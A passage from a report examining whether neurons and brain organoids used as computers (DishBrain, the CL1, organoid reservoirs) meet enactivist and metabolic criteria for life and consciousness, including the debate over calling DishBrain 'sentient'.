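Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, because it depends on every possible cause of the input. Free energy, *F*, is easier to work with:

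*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

*D* measures how far the system's current guess about the causes of its input is from the best guess its model allows. *D* can't be negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. It can lower its free energy by improving its guess, which reduces *D*, or by acting to make its next input more probable. Friston calls the whole process active inference.

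This suggested the feedback rule. If the neurons act to make their input predictable, random noise after every miss should lead them to change their firing until they miss less often. The theory also offers an explanation for the silent version of the game. Silence is easy to predict, but the ball restarts in a random direction after a miss, so hitting it still makes the neurons' input more predictable.

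To test the theory more directly, Kagan and colleagues estimated the entropy of the neurons' firing, a standard measure of how unpredictable it was. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during the game than at rest and rose after the random noise. But silence also raised entropy, and to a higher level than the noise did once the team had adjusted for the number of spikes. The measure is also indirect, because surprise depends on how probable an input is under the system's model, while the team measured the neurons' output and had no independent evidence of what the neurons' model was. Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but not conclusive.

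A simpler explanation may also fit the results. Kagan and colleagues note that the regular pulses after a hit could stabilise the connections between neurons, while the noise after a miss could disrupt them. Firing patterns that happened to produce hits would then tend to persist, whether or not the culture was predicting anything. Supporters of the free energy principle can say this is how neurons reduce their free energy. But if the mechanism explains the improvement on its own, the improvement is weak evidence for the principle.

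It would help to give some cultures the same amount of noise at times unrelated to their misses. If these cultures also improved, the noise might be helping in some general way, such as by making the neurons more active. If they didn't, the timing must matter. Kagan and colleagues suggest testing stimulation disconnected from the game.

### Avoiding surprise and staying alive

In *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer make the enactivist case against treating the free energy principle as an account of life. In the principle's usual form, a system persists because it keeps returning to a limited range of probable states. But an organism grows, ages and finds new ways to live, so that range keeps changing. The principle also identifies a system by a statistical boundary between its internal states and the outside world. A system can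 have such a boundary without having produced it, whereas a living cell has to make its own membrane.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave develops a related objection in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Many lifeless things, such as stones, also stay within a narrow range of states, so this can't be what makes something alive. Nave argues that the principle describes stability well but leaves out the metabolic activity that, as Jonas held, makes survival matter to an organism.

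Defenders of the principle reply that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. A fish has evolved a body and brain for which being in water is highly probable and being on land highly improbable, so a fish that avoids surprise also avoids suffocating. They give a similar answer to the old puzzle of why creatures that avoid surprise don't sit in a dark, quiet room. An animal expects to eat, so its hunger in an empty room would become more and more surprising.

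As for the stones, Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018), whom the DishBrain team cites, distinguish systems that synchronise with their surroundings, such as two coupled pendulums, from organisms that act based on the likely consequences. Kagan and colleagues likewise say that an account based only on minimising average surprise may be too simple, because active inference also involves choosing actions based on the surprise expected to follow.

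The reply works reasonably well for the fish because evolution has matched what a fish expects to what keeps it alive. Without that match, a creature could be very good at avoiding surprise and still die. An enactivist would add that the fish's metabolism explains why water is good for it, and that calling the good states "expected" takes this for granted.

DishBrain's neurons have no such match between the ball and their survival. Cortical neurons did not evolve to play Pong, and the position of a simulated ball carries no information about sugar or oxygen. The engineers chose to follow a hit with a predictable signal and a miss with noise. If the theory is right, reversing that rule would have taught the neurons to miss, without changing how well they were fed. Even if the experiment confirmed that neurons avoid surprise, it would not show that they were doing anything to stay alive.

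### The word "sentience"

In this report, sentience means the capacity for felt experience, especially experience that feels good or bad. Kagan and colleagues used the word in a much weaker sense, to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They took this definition from earlier work by Friston and two co-authors, but few people who saw the word in the paper's title would have guessed that it meant this.

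In a letter to the journal *Neuron*, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the study's central claim that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". They also defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists. According to its declaration of interests, the neuroscientists Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and 28 others, mostly neuroscientists, signed it as co-authors.

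The DishBrain team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They deny that they chose the word "sentience" to attract publicity and write that their intention was "deflationary". Work on the free energy principle already uses "surprise" and "belief" for mathematical quantities, and they meant "sentience" in the same way. They had added a clear definition after comments on an earlier draft, and they propose that future papers include glossaries.

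The definition does answer the charge that they claimed the neurons had feelings, but they didn't need the word "sentient", since "responsive" would have conveyed the same thing without the risk of confusion. A computer program that learns to play Pong from data about the ball would arguably be sentient in this sense too, because it responds to its input through internal processes that adapt. The word therefore isn't much help in determining whether living tissue makes a difference to the mind.

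Seth avoids "sentience" partly because of this ambiguity, and cites the DishBrain papers as examples of the weaker use. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, thinks enactivists can make a plausible case that all organisms feel. But he finds a gap in the argument, because responding differently to what is good or bad for you doesn't establish that you experience it as pleasant or unpleasant. The case for DishBrain's sentience has a further gap, because a missed ball isn't bad for the neurons.

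The dispute also concerned credit for earlier work. Kagan and colleagues had described their study as the first to establish goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish. That claim is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments in which Steve Potter's group trained an animat to move in a chosen direction. The DishBrain paper cites one of these experiments. In their reply, Kagan and colleagues admit that their introduction left out some relevant studies, for lack of space, they say. DishBrain's advances over the animats seem to be its faster equipment, human neurons and much larger set of comparisons.

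Both sides agreed that misunderstandings shouldn't drive the ethical debate, but the wording has already influenced it. In *Playing Brains*, ethicists use the DishBrain team's own assumptions to argue that the design might create artificial suffering. If the neurons did find unpredictable stimulation unpleasant, the experiment would consist largely of hurting them for their mistakes. But changes in their firing don't show that they find anything unpleasant.

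### Neurons compared with learning algorithms

Khajehnejad and colleagues later compared DishBrain with three algorithms that use deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes, and repeated the training from 150 random starting points. The neurons averaged more hits per rally than any algorithm, and only the neurons significantly increased their rally length.

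After training for tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms overtook the cultures. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore claim that the neurons have better *sample efficiency* (they learn more from a small number of attempts), but not that they are better at Pong.

Even this narrower claim depends on whether the algorithms had a fair chance. The researchers gave them three kinds of input:

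| Input to the algorithm | Possible disadvantage |
|---|---|
| The difference between the last two images of the game, each 40 by 40 pixels | Khajehnejad and colleagues say that using the difference noticeably worsened performance. |
| The changes in four numbers giving the positions of the ball and the paddle | The changes show that the ball is rising, but not whether it is above the paddle. |
| Two numbers giving the position of the ball | The input apparently leaves out where the paddle is. |

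The neurons, by contrast, received the position of the ball relative to the paddle, which is what a player needs to know. An algorithm given the same information might have learned much faster. The researchers tried other settings for the algorithms, such as different learning rates, and their conclusion didn't change, but new settings couldn't supply the missing information. It would be worth repeating the comparison with the ball's relative position as the input before concluding that neurons are more efficient.

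Some results favoured the algorithms over the neurons. When the algorithms received only the ball's position, all three had a higher share of long rallies than the human cultures in the first five minutes, and one still did in the last fifteen.

This study isn't an independent replication, because it uses the DishBrain system and shares several authors with the original experiment. Cortical Labs also has a commercial interest, since it now sells the CL1, a computer containing neurons. None of this makes the results wrong, but the evidence would be much stronger if a group with its own equipment and no stake in the company found the same improvement.

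If it held up, better sample efficiency would be useful to engineers but would do little to support the metabolism requirement. A computational functionalist could say the neurons run a better learning algorithm, which someone might one day copy in silicon. Khajehnejad and colleagues tried an artificial agent based on active inference, and it learned faster than the standard algorithms.

### The five questions

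| Question | The neurons | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes. They live on nutrients in the liquid around them. | Only in the neurons. The chip and the computer use electricity. |
| Self-production | Partly. Each cell maintains itself, and the culture forms new connections. | No. Nothing in it makes or repairs the chip or the computer. |
| Precariousness | Yes for each cell. The neurons also rely on supporting cells in the culture. | No. If the cells die, the electronics remain intact. |
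| Adaptivity | Their firing changes after a miss, but a miss is no threat to their survival. | It gets better at hitting the ball, which does nothing to keep it going. |
| Behaviour | Playing well brings them no food. | No. Technicians look after the culture whatever the score. |

Unlike the Reading robot, DishBrain provides good evidence that the consequences of the neurons' activity changed what they did next. Their improvement at Pong can't have come from a decoder that learned to interpret their activity. But this change isn't adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, because nothing in the game threatened the neurons' survival.

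Missing the ball changed the stimulation the neurons received but not their food supply. The cultures lived in an incubator at 36 °C, and researchers replaced half of their nutrient medium every two days, always after the recording sessions and regardless of the score.

The noise that followed a miss probably did the neurons very little harm, if any. Its pulses were twice as strong as the ones that signalled the ball and could force neurons to fire, which uses energy. Seth's argument gives some reason to take the connection between a neuron's signalling and its upkeep seriously. But in early tests, cultures survived an hour of pulses up to 20 times as strong as the noise, with no significant change in their spontaneous activity afterwards.

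Long sessions did endanger the cells, which could not tolerate more than an hour and a half, probably because the liquid warmed up and evaporated, leaving the remainder too concentrated. The neurons could not cool the liquid or end the session early by moving the paddle. Engineers could connect a feeding pump to the score, but in DishBrain a culture would have been fed on schedule even if it never hit the ball.

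## Neurons and brain organoids used as computers

The CL1, which Cortical Labs developed after DishBrain, is a computer with its own pump, heater and gas supply, so its human neurons can live outside an incubator. Other groups compute with brain organoids, small three-dimensional tissues, grown from stem cells, that reproduce some features of a developing brain. An organoid is more like a brain than a flat layer of neurons is, but it has no blood supply, and the cells in its middle often die.

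Equipment and technicians keep both kinds of tissue alive, and in many of the experiments ordinary software does much of the computing.

### Life support in the CL1

Neurons are hard to keep alive outside an incubator for more than three or four hours. In *Design and Creation of a Perfusion Circuit for Advanced Long-term Neuromodulation*, Doherty, Azadi and colleagues describe the prototype that Cortical Labs built to keep them alive longer. A pump moves nutrient liquid past the cells, and a plate heats the liquid. A chamber mixes oxygen and carbon dioxide, which diffuse into the liquid, where the carbon dioxide helps set the acidity. A filter removes the waste products lactic acid and ammonium chloride but leaves the protein and glucose. A controller keeps the temperature at 37.5 °C, the pH at 7.4 and the dissolved oxygen above 70%.

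In an animal, the heart, lungs and kidneys do most of this. Brett Kagan, who led the DishBrain study, described the CL1 to The Independent as "like a body in a box". The prototype kept neurons alive for 28 days, and the liquid needed changing only once every two weeks. Its neurons also played Pong over a period of 18 hours, whereas DishBrain's cells could not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half.

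The finished machine keeps neurons alive for up to six months, according to Cortical Labs' *Introducing the CL1*. All About Industries, a trade publication, attributes this limit to the life support and adds that some cells have lasted a year. That explanation is plausible. Most neurons in a person's cortex live as long as the person does, so the cells in the machine probably die because it sustains them less well than a body would, not because they have reached the end of a natural lifespan.

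People still do some of the work of maintaining neurons in the CL1, which Cortical Labs calls "self-contained". Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (*Embodied Neurocomputation*, 2026) ran an experiment with 26 cultures in four groups and relied on the built-in pump for only one group. For the other three, they used the CL1 as a small incubator and changed the liquid by hand every day. The neurons had already spent 60 days maturing in a conventional incubator. Before that, they had been in liquid nitrogen, so they had probably already died once by Maturana and Varela's strict standard.

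Zhou and colleagues also measured the power use of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. A human brain runs roughly 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts. At that rate, 200,000 neurons would need about 0.00005 watts, so the CL1 uses nearly half a million times as much power as its neurons. This estimate is rough because a cultured neuron may use less energy than one in a brain, and part of the electricity goes to recording and computing. But it shows that the neurons' chemistry accounts for a tiny part of the energy needed to keep them alive and use them.

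In August 2026, the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs unveiled a rack of 20 CL1s. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the rack holds 16 million neurons, about as many as a frog's brain, and uses 800 to 1,000 watts. That total assumes 800,000 neurons per machine, a figure also given in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). But Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 per machine, which would make four million in total. Zhou and colleagues put 200,000 neurons on their mixed chips.

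Comparing the rack with a frog is misleading either way. A frog's neurons form one network that runs one body, while the rack holds 20 separate cultures, and cells in one culture can't grow connections to cells in another. IO+ also points out that nobody has published benchmarks comparing the rack with ordinary servers, so its low power use doesn't yet show that it is efficient.

### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of a CL1 with 200,000 neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the character wandering through corridors, firing at enemies and dying often. The neurons got the same kind of feedback as in DishBrain. Kagan warned against concluding that the neurons liked the game, and compared the question to asking whether a computer likes the reward function of a learning algorithm.

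The software did much more than in DishBrain. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote a program that converted the game's images and distances into pulses for the neurons. A decoder then turned the neurons' spikes into moves, using an artificial neural network that learned during the game.

Buntz (2026) reports in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that the documentation warns that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it may learn to choose the moves itself, with little help from the neurons. Cole noticed this problem and added settings that disable parts of the system so that other people can test whether the neurons matter.

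According to Scientific American, the algorithm did better with the neurons than without them, which suggests that the neurons contributed something. But unpredictable spikes could help a learning algorithm simply by making it try more moves. A stricter comparison would give the same software artificial random spikes in place of the neurons' activity. Without that comparison, the Doom result is much weaker evidence of learning by living tissue than the Pong result, because the decoder DishBrain used for Pong did not learn.

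### Looking for "food" in a simulated grid

Zhou and colleagues at Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe avoided this problem by keeping all the software fixed during each trial. The neurons controlled an agent in a simulated 6-by-6 grid. At each step, the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it had to reach a target called "food" by following a simulated smell.

The computer signalled where the smell was strongest by pulsing one group of electrodes at different rates. In one of the successful settings, the rate was 4 pulses a second for left, 22 for straight ahead and 40 for right or behind. Three other groups of electrodes each represented a move, and the agent made the move whose group recorded the most firing relative to its usual rate. In the later experiments, these three groups were equally far from the pulsed group, so the neurons had to respond to a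 change in pulse rate by firing more in a particular place.

Nobody knew which pulses would work best, so the team tried 1,296 combinations of six settings, such as pulse strength and rate. This took over 4,000 hours. They narrowed the combinations down to 64 and then to 12 that consistently produced learning.

With the best 1% of settings, the neurons chose the right move 39% of the time in the first of five rounds and 53% in the last. Random choices would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy didn't rise steadily, as it was 33% in the second round and 39% in the fourth.

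A search through so many combinations is likely to turn up some that succeed by luck. As a control, Zhou and colleagues took the best recordings and reassigned the moves to the wrong groups of electrodes. On average, the improvement disappeared. That doesn't rule out luck, because they had selected these recordings for doing well with the right assignment, and a lucky recording would also do worse with a wrong one. Learning occurred again when they used the chosen settings on different cultures in different sessions, which is better evidence against luck.

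The neurons may also have learned less than the task suggests. When the team swapped only left and right in the analysis, about two thirds of the improvement remained. Zhou and colleagues explain that most of the learning involved the forward move. The neurons apparently learned when to go straight ahead, and there is less evidence that they learned to tell left from right.

The best cultures earned 1.18 to 1.25 times as much reward as a standard learning algorithm did in the same number of steps. The algorithm needed at least four times as many rounds to match them. This supports the earlier claim that neurons learn from little practice, though Cortical Labs was again involved.

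Reaching the "food" did not feed the neurons. In the rounds that showed learning, a person changed the neurons' liquid daily, no matter how often the agent reached its target.

### Reservoir computing

In reservoir computing, researchers send a signal into a complicated system, the reservoir, which turns it into a larger and more varied pattern of activity. They then train a simple program, the readout, to interpret the pattern. All the training takes place in the readout (Nichele, 2026, *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*), so tissue used as the reservoir doesn't have to learn.

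A small example shows how this works. Suppose a culture has two input electrodes, A and B, and the readout should give 1 if exactly one of them pulses and 0 otherwise. Adding up the inputs doesn't work. If A alone has to give 1 and B alone has to give 1, then both together give 2. But suppose the culture contains a neuron that responds to A, another that responds to B, and a third that fires only when both electrodes pulse:

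| Pulses | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the right answers. Training the readout means finding the numbers to multiply the neurons' activity by, in this case 1, 1 and −2. Using 0, 0 and 1 instead, with the same neurons, would show whether both electrodes had pulsed. The third neuron is essential to the first task, but it was there before training and doesn't change when the task does.

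A good reservoir also keeps a trace of recent inputs, much as ripples remain on a pond after a stone lands. A reservoir doesn't have to be alive. In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water as one. Motors made ripples, a camera filmed them, and a trained readout solved the task in the table and distinguished the spoken words "zero" and "one". Nobody would take this as evidence that the water has a mind, so the same success with neurons can't be good evidence that they have one.

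Evolved neural wiring doesn't seem to be especially helpful for reservoir computing. In Nichele's simulations, randomly wired reservoirs often did better than reservoirs of the same size with the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*. That makes sense, because the worm's wiring evolved to keep the worm alive, while a reservoir only has to produce varied activity.

In September 2026, Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln released a preprint testing the CL1 as a reservoir. According to *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, a report by the Turkish news outlet Yeni Akit, the neurons showed both properties from the examples above, a short-term memory and a response that isn't just the sum of the inputs. The team also had the CL1 play the racing game Mario Kart. Samitha Somathilaka, a researcher in the laboratory,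 said that training the neurons themselves for the whole task could take days, while the reservoir method takes minutes.

In unpublished follow-up work, the team found that the CL1 still "remembered" Mario Kart after training on other tasks. The neurons may not have needed to remember the game, because with a reservoir, a computer can store a separate readout for each task and load the right one when needed. The neurons would then only have to keep responding to the same signals in roughly the same way.

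Reservoir computing can even work better when the tissue changes less. *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) describes a method that stabilises a culture's activity before training the readout. The method improved both accuracy and how long the trained system kept working by about 300%. The navigation study, by contrast, aimed to make the neurons change.

The readout can also keep learning while the neurons are active. According to Technology Networks' *Researchers Train Living Brain Cells To Perform a Pattern Learning Task*, a Japanese team produced waves of various shapes from the activity of rat neurons by continuously correcting the readout. The method trains the readout, although the article's title describes training the cells. The team hopes to make the waves more stable after training stops.

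### Growing an organoid and computing with it

To grow a human brain organoid, scientists usually start with skin or blood cells and turn them back into stem cells. They let a few thousand stem cells clump together and add chemicals that steer the clump towards brain tissue. The cells then multiply, specialise and form layers that look somewhat like those of an early cortex. After some months the neurons have connected to each other and fire on their own. An organoid organises itself much more than a flat culture does, because no one has to place each cell or build a scaffold for the layers.

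Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, trace the method to work on mouse and human cells from 2008 onwards. They think three-dimensional growth matters because it reproduces some of the variety and arrangement of the brain's cells. But they note that engineered networks don't fully reproduce the brain's specialised, connected regions. Some groups try to get closer by fusing several organoids into an "assembloid".

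In 2023, Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues proposed a research programme called *organoid intelligence*, which would use organoids for computing and for studying learning and disease. Organoids at the time typically contained tens of thousands of cells, and the programme aims for about ten million. It also calls for electrodes that wrap around the tissue and channels that bring in nutrients and carry away waste. Larger organoids depend more on these channels to be useful.

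Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues described in 2023, is a reservoir computer with an organoid as the reservoir. The team converted recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into pulses and trained a readout to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. The readout was about 78% accurate.

The organoid may also have done some of the learning. Cai and colleagues found that its connections changed with repeated stimulation, and that accuracy did not improve in the same way when they used a drug that blocks such changes. If so, it became a better reservoir, but only the readout received the right answers, so only the readout can have learned to name the speakers.

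Researchers at the University of Bristol used brain organoids to read Braille in 2026. They scanned each letter with a touch sensor, converted its measurements into pulses, and sent these to organoids of about 10,000 cells. A machine-learning algorithm identified the letter correctly 61% of the time from one organoid's response and 83% of the time from three organoids' responses, according to New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. Using three organoids also made the system less sensitive to noise.

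The headline's claim that the organoids can read is too strong. The article explains that the algorithm did the classifying and that the team didn't teach the organoids to recognise Braille. Running the same algorithm directly on the sensor's measurements and comparing the results would show whether the organoids made the task easier. Using three organoids could have improved the results only because errors in one response cancelled out errors in another.

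The Swiss company FinalSpark lets researchers experiment on organoids over the internet through its Neuroplatform. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reports that each organoid connects to eight electrodes, and that users can expose the neurons to dopamine and serotonin to train them. In an animal, dopamine helps link actions to rewards such as food. On the Neuroplatform, a program controls when dopamine is released, and its release doesn't bring the organoid any food.

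FinalSpark also automated the flow of nutrient liquid, partly so that people would disturb the tissue less. In 2024, the company reported that organoids on its Neuroplatform could live for more than 100 days, and that it had used over 1,000 of them in three years. Users can therefore expect to replace organoids.

### Balancing a pole

An experiment with organoids at the University of California, Santa Cruz, provides better evidence that the tissue learned. Ash Robbins and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with an upright pole hinged to it. The cart has to keep moving to stop the pole from falling, like a hand balancing a ruler on its palm. The organoid's activity moved the cart, and the computer sent signals about the pole back to the organoid.

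When an organoid's recent attempts were worse than its average, an algorithm sent a burst of rapid pulses to neurons it chose based on what had happened after earlier bursts. Jacobs reports in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* that organoids trained this way reached the researchers' standard of good control in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times as often as those that received random bursts or none.

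Both the algorithm and the organoid were learning. The algorithm learned which bursts helped, and those bursts changed the tissue's responses. The poor results from random bursts show that stimulation alone wasn't enough. But the algorithm tracked the score and decided when the organoid needed correcting, so it would be misleading to credit the organoid alone. The improvement also disappeared after the organoids had been inactive for about 45 minutes.

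Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the experiment, thinks it shows that cortical tissue has its own capacity for adaptive computation. In Technology Networks' *Brain Organoids Can Be Trained To Solve a Goal-Directed Task*, he points out that the organoids had "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue" and improved anyway. Some enactivists might find this uncomfortable, because it means tissue can get better at a task without having a stake in it. But they can accept the result and still deny that the organoid was pursuing a goal. Only the researchers wanted the pole to stay up, and a fallen pole did the organoid no harm.

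### Living without blood

Organoids have trouble getting enough oxygen because, as in cultured muscle, it has to diffuse in from the surface. Once an organoid is more than about half a millimetre across, the cells in the middle usually start to die, though the outside can keep growing around the dead core. Laboratories often shake or stir the dishes to bring fresh liquid to the organoid's surface, but this does little for cells deeper inside.

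Even the surviving cells are in poor condition. Aparna Bhaduri and colleagues (2020) found that cells in cortical organoids had more active stress genes, including genes for breaking down sugar without oxygen, and were less clearly specialised than cells in tissue from developing human brains. When the team transplanted organoid cells into mouse brains, the stress decreased and the cells specialised better. This suggests that much of the problem comes from conditions in the dish, and that the cells can recover in a body.

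Several groups have tried to get more oxygen into the tissue. Stefano Giandomenico, Madeline Lancaster and colleagues cut organoids into slices and grew them at the surface of the liquid, where one side was in contact with air. Bilal Cakir and colleagues genetically altered some of the stem cells to form tubes like blood vessels. Fewer cells in the middle of the organoids died, but the tubes are of limited use without a heart to pump blood through them.

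Transplanting an organoid into an animal also gives it a blood supply pumped by a heart. Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues (2022) put human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, and the rats' blood vessels grew into them. Some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers also trained rats to lick a spout for water when light activated the human neurons.

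In these rats, unlike in any of the machines discussed so far, the tissue's activity helps obtain something the tissue needs. The human neurons' firing leads the rat to drink, and the water keeps the rat's blood flowing to the neurons. But the rat already had a brain, needs and presumably experiences. The experiment shows how tissue can become part of a living organism, and gives no reason to think the rat has a second mind.

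In a healthy brain, blood vessels also widen when nearby neurons become more active, which brings those neurons extra oxygen. In an organoid without a blood supply, firing only uses up oxygen. An organoid whose neurons fired more while balancing the pole would, if anything, have left less oxygen for the cells in its middle.

### Who does the work?

| Question | Neurons in a CL1 | Brain organoid in a dish |
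|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes. They use glucose that a pump or a technician supplies. | Yes, but the cells in the middle may not get enough oxygen. |
| Self-production | Partly. Each cell maintains itself and forms connections. | More fully. It grows new cells and arranges them in layers, though its core may die. |
| Precariousness | Yes for each cell. The machine keeps running if they die. | Yes for each cell. The cells also depend on one another to develop. |
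| Adaptivity | A controller corrects the temperature, oxygen and acidity. There is no evidence that the neurons' firing does. | Cells short of oxygen change how they use sugar. The organoid can't improve its supply. |
| Behaviour | Finding simulated "food" brings them none. | Balancing the pole brings it no food. |

An organoid does better than a flat culture on self-production because it is still developing. In the navigation study, researchers prevented this kind of growth. A week after putting the neurons on the chip, they added a drug for a day to stop cells from dividing. That makes sense for building a stable computer, but it makes the culture less like an organism.

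The CL1 as a whole is the first machine in this survey with something that looks like adaptivity that benefits living tissue. When oxygen gets too low, the controller detects the drop and supplies more. One could therefore argue that the neurons and the box together form a system that looks after itself, as a brain and a body do.

The CL1's pump keeps the neurons alive, but the neurons do nothing to keep the pump running, and it would continue to circulate liquid if they died. In an animal, by contrast, the heart and lungs keep the brain alive and the brain keeps the lungs breathing, so each would soon fail without the other.

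This is also why "a body in a box" would not satisfy Cosmelli and Thompson, who required a brain in a vat to control its substitute body. The CL1 regulates the neurons' surroundings, and its software gives them a simulated world to interact with, but the neurons don't control their life support. FinalSpark has built part of what that control would require, since its users can control the Neuroplatform's pumps through software. A program could make the flow depend on how an organoid fires, although a person would still have to fill the tank.

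### Islands of awareness

Seth considers brain organoids an interesting test case because they are made of the same material as brains. Doubts about whether silicon can be conscious therefore don't apply to them, though doubts remain about their size, their structure and what they do. Chatbots seem conscious to many people because they talk, whereas organoids are easy to dismiss because they do nothing that would suggest consciousness.

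Tim Bayne, Seth and Marcello Massimini (2020) gave the name *island of awareness* to a conscious system whose experience isn't shaped by signals from the world or the body, and which can't express anything through movement. They discuss three possible cases. The first is an organoid, and the second is a brain kept functioning outside the body. The second became more plausible in 2019, when researchers at Yale pumped a blood substitute through pig brains four hours after death and restored some cellular functions. The third is part of a human brain that surgeons have disconnected from the rest to treat severe epilepsy, leaving its blood supply intact.

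An organoid wired to a cart or a grid is not strictly an island, because it receives signals and acts on a simulated world. An organoid left alone in an incubator fits the description better. Connecting it to a computer wouldn't change how the tissue stays alive, so the connection would matter only if consciousness depends on exchanging signals with some kind of world.

The idea fits poorly with Seth's own argument from bodily regulation, since an island has no body to regulate. Seth could reply that a disconnected part of a person's brain spent years helping to regulate a body and might still work in much the same way. An organoid in a dish has never done this, so it could be conscious only if the self-maintenance of its cells and the activity of its networks were enough.

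Enactivists who think that consciousness requires a stake in staying alive find it harder to accept that islands are possible, because a disconnected part of a brain lives on blood from a heart it no longer helps to control. If such a part were conscious, a system could be conscious without keeping itself alive, as long as something else did. That would remove one objection to the idea that a CL1 or an organoid could be conscious, but it would not show that either is.

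So far, the evidence from patients counts against such islands. In 2025, a team including Massimini reported that the disconnected cortex of children who had undergone this surgery produced large slow waves, like those of deep sleep, while the children were awake. People woken from deep sleep usually report little or no experience, so the disconnected tissue probably has little or none either, even though it is mature, well supplied with blood and far larger than any organoid.

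## Which part has to be alive: the cases compared

The table answers the five questions for all the main systems described so far. Each entry lists the levels at which the answer is yes: the single cell, the tissue, or the whole system, including any chip, frame or pump. Xenobots and anthrobots have no synthetic parts, so their tissue is the whole system. The last row, included for comparison, covers the human brain tissue that researchers transplanted into rats, and "whole" there means the rat.

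| System | Energy | Self-production | Precariousness | Adaptivity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobot, with or without neurons | Cell, whole | Cell; whole until the yolk runs out | Cell; whole only loosely | Cell; whole in repairing wounds | None |
| Anthrobot | Cell, whole | Cell, whole | Cell; whole only loosely | Cell; whole in repairing wounds | None |
| Muscle-driven robot | Cell, tissue | Cell; tissue partly | Cell; tissue partly | Cell | Tissue, if exercise preserves it |
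| Reading robot | Cell, tissue | Cell; tissue partly | Cell; tissue partly | Cell | None |
| DishBrain | Cell, tissue | Cell; tissue partly | Cell; tissue partly | Cell | None |
| CL1 | Cell, tissue | Cell; tissue partly | Cell; tissue partly | Cell; whole partly, through its controller | None |
| Brain organoid in a dish | Cell, tissue | Cell, tissue | Cell; tissue partly | Cell | None |
| Brain organoid in a rat | All | All | All | Cell, whole | Tissue, whole |

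Cells meet almost all the criteria, including adaptivity in a modest sense, because animal cells adjust their chemistry when, for example, oxygen runs short. Whole machines with synthetic parts fail most of the criteria. The CL1 is the only partial exception, as its controller protects the neurons without any help from them. Xenobots and anthrobots come closest to meeting the criteria as wholes, but they do very little.

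The behaviour column is nearly empty because laboratories feed their tissue regardless of what it does. But if Chintaluri and Vogels are right that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves, "cell" belongs in that column for systems with such neurons. The firing itself, rather than steering a robot or hitting a ball, would help the cell survive.

Solé and colleagues compare many of the same systems on three graded scales, for spatial, developmental and computational complexity. None of these scales measures how far a system keeps itself alive, so an organoid could rank high on all three while depending entirely on a technician to keep it alive. The scales are useful for comparing what systems can do, but they can't be used to determine whether any of them meets the metabolism requirement.

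### Three answers

Someone who accepts the metabolism requirement still has to decide what it applies to. One answer, which could be called the *parts answer*, is that it is enough for the parts that carry out mental functions to consist of living cells, regardless of who or what keeps them alive. This fits the view that consciousness depends on some property of living material.

Seth discusses the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal for what that property might be. A bacterium's metabolism maintains a voltage across its membrane. Lane thinks this voltage reflects the overall condition of the cell in its surroundings and could be a physical basis for feeling. Animal cells contain mitochondria, energy-producing structures that descend from bacteria and have similar membranes. Lane suggests that the electromagnetic fields mitochondria produce may influence how neurons fire, and that anaesthetics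 work by disrupting the processes that generate them. Neurons in a CL1 have mitochondria too, so they would have this property.

The parts answer makes the requirement very easy to meet. Even a donated kidney on its way to a hospital meets it, though this doesn't imply that the kidney feels anything, because the requirement is only a necessary condition. But the answer still needs to identify the property that matters. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that biological naturalists often leave unclear what animals have that computers lack, or why it matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If the important property were a certain kind of electromagnetic field, for example, a nonliving device that produced the same field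 would do just as well.

Enactivists give the *whole-system answer*, that whatever has the mind must also keep itself going. Bishop and Nasuto's argument about the Reading robot relies on this answer. Cosmelli and Thompson defend it in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010) by asking what engineers would have to build to keep a human brain working in a vat.

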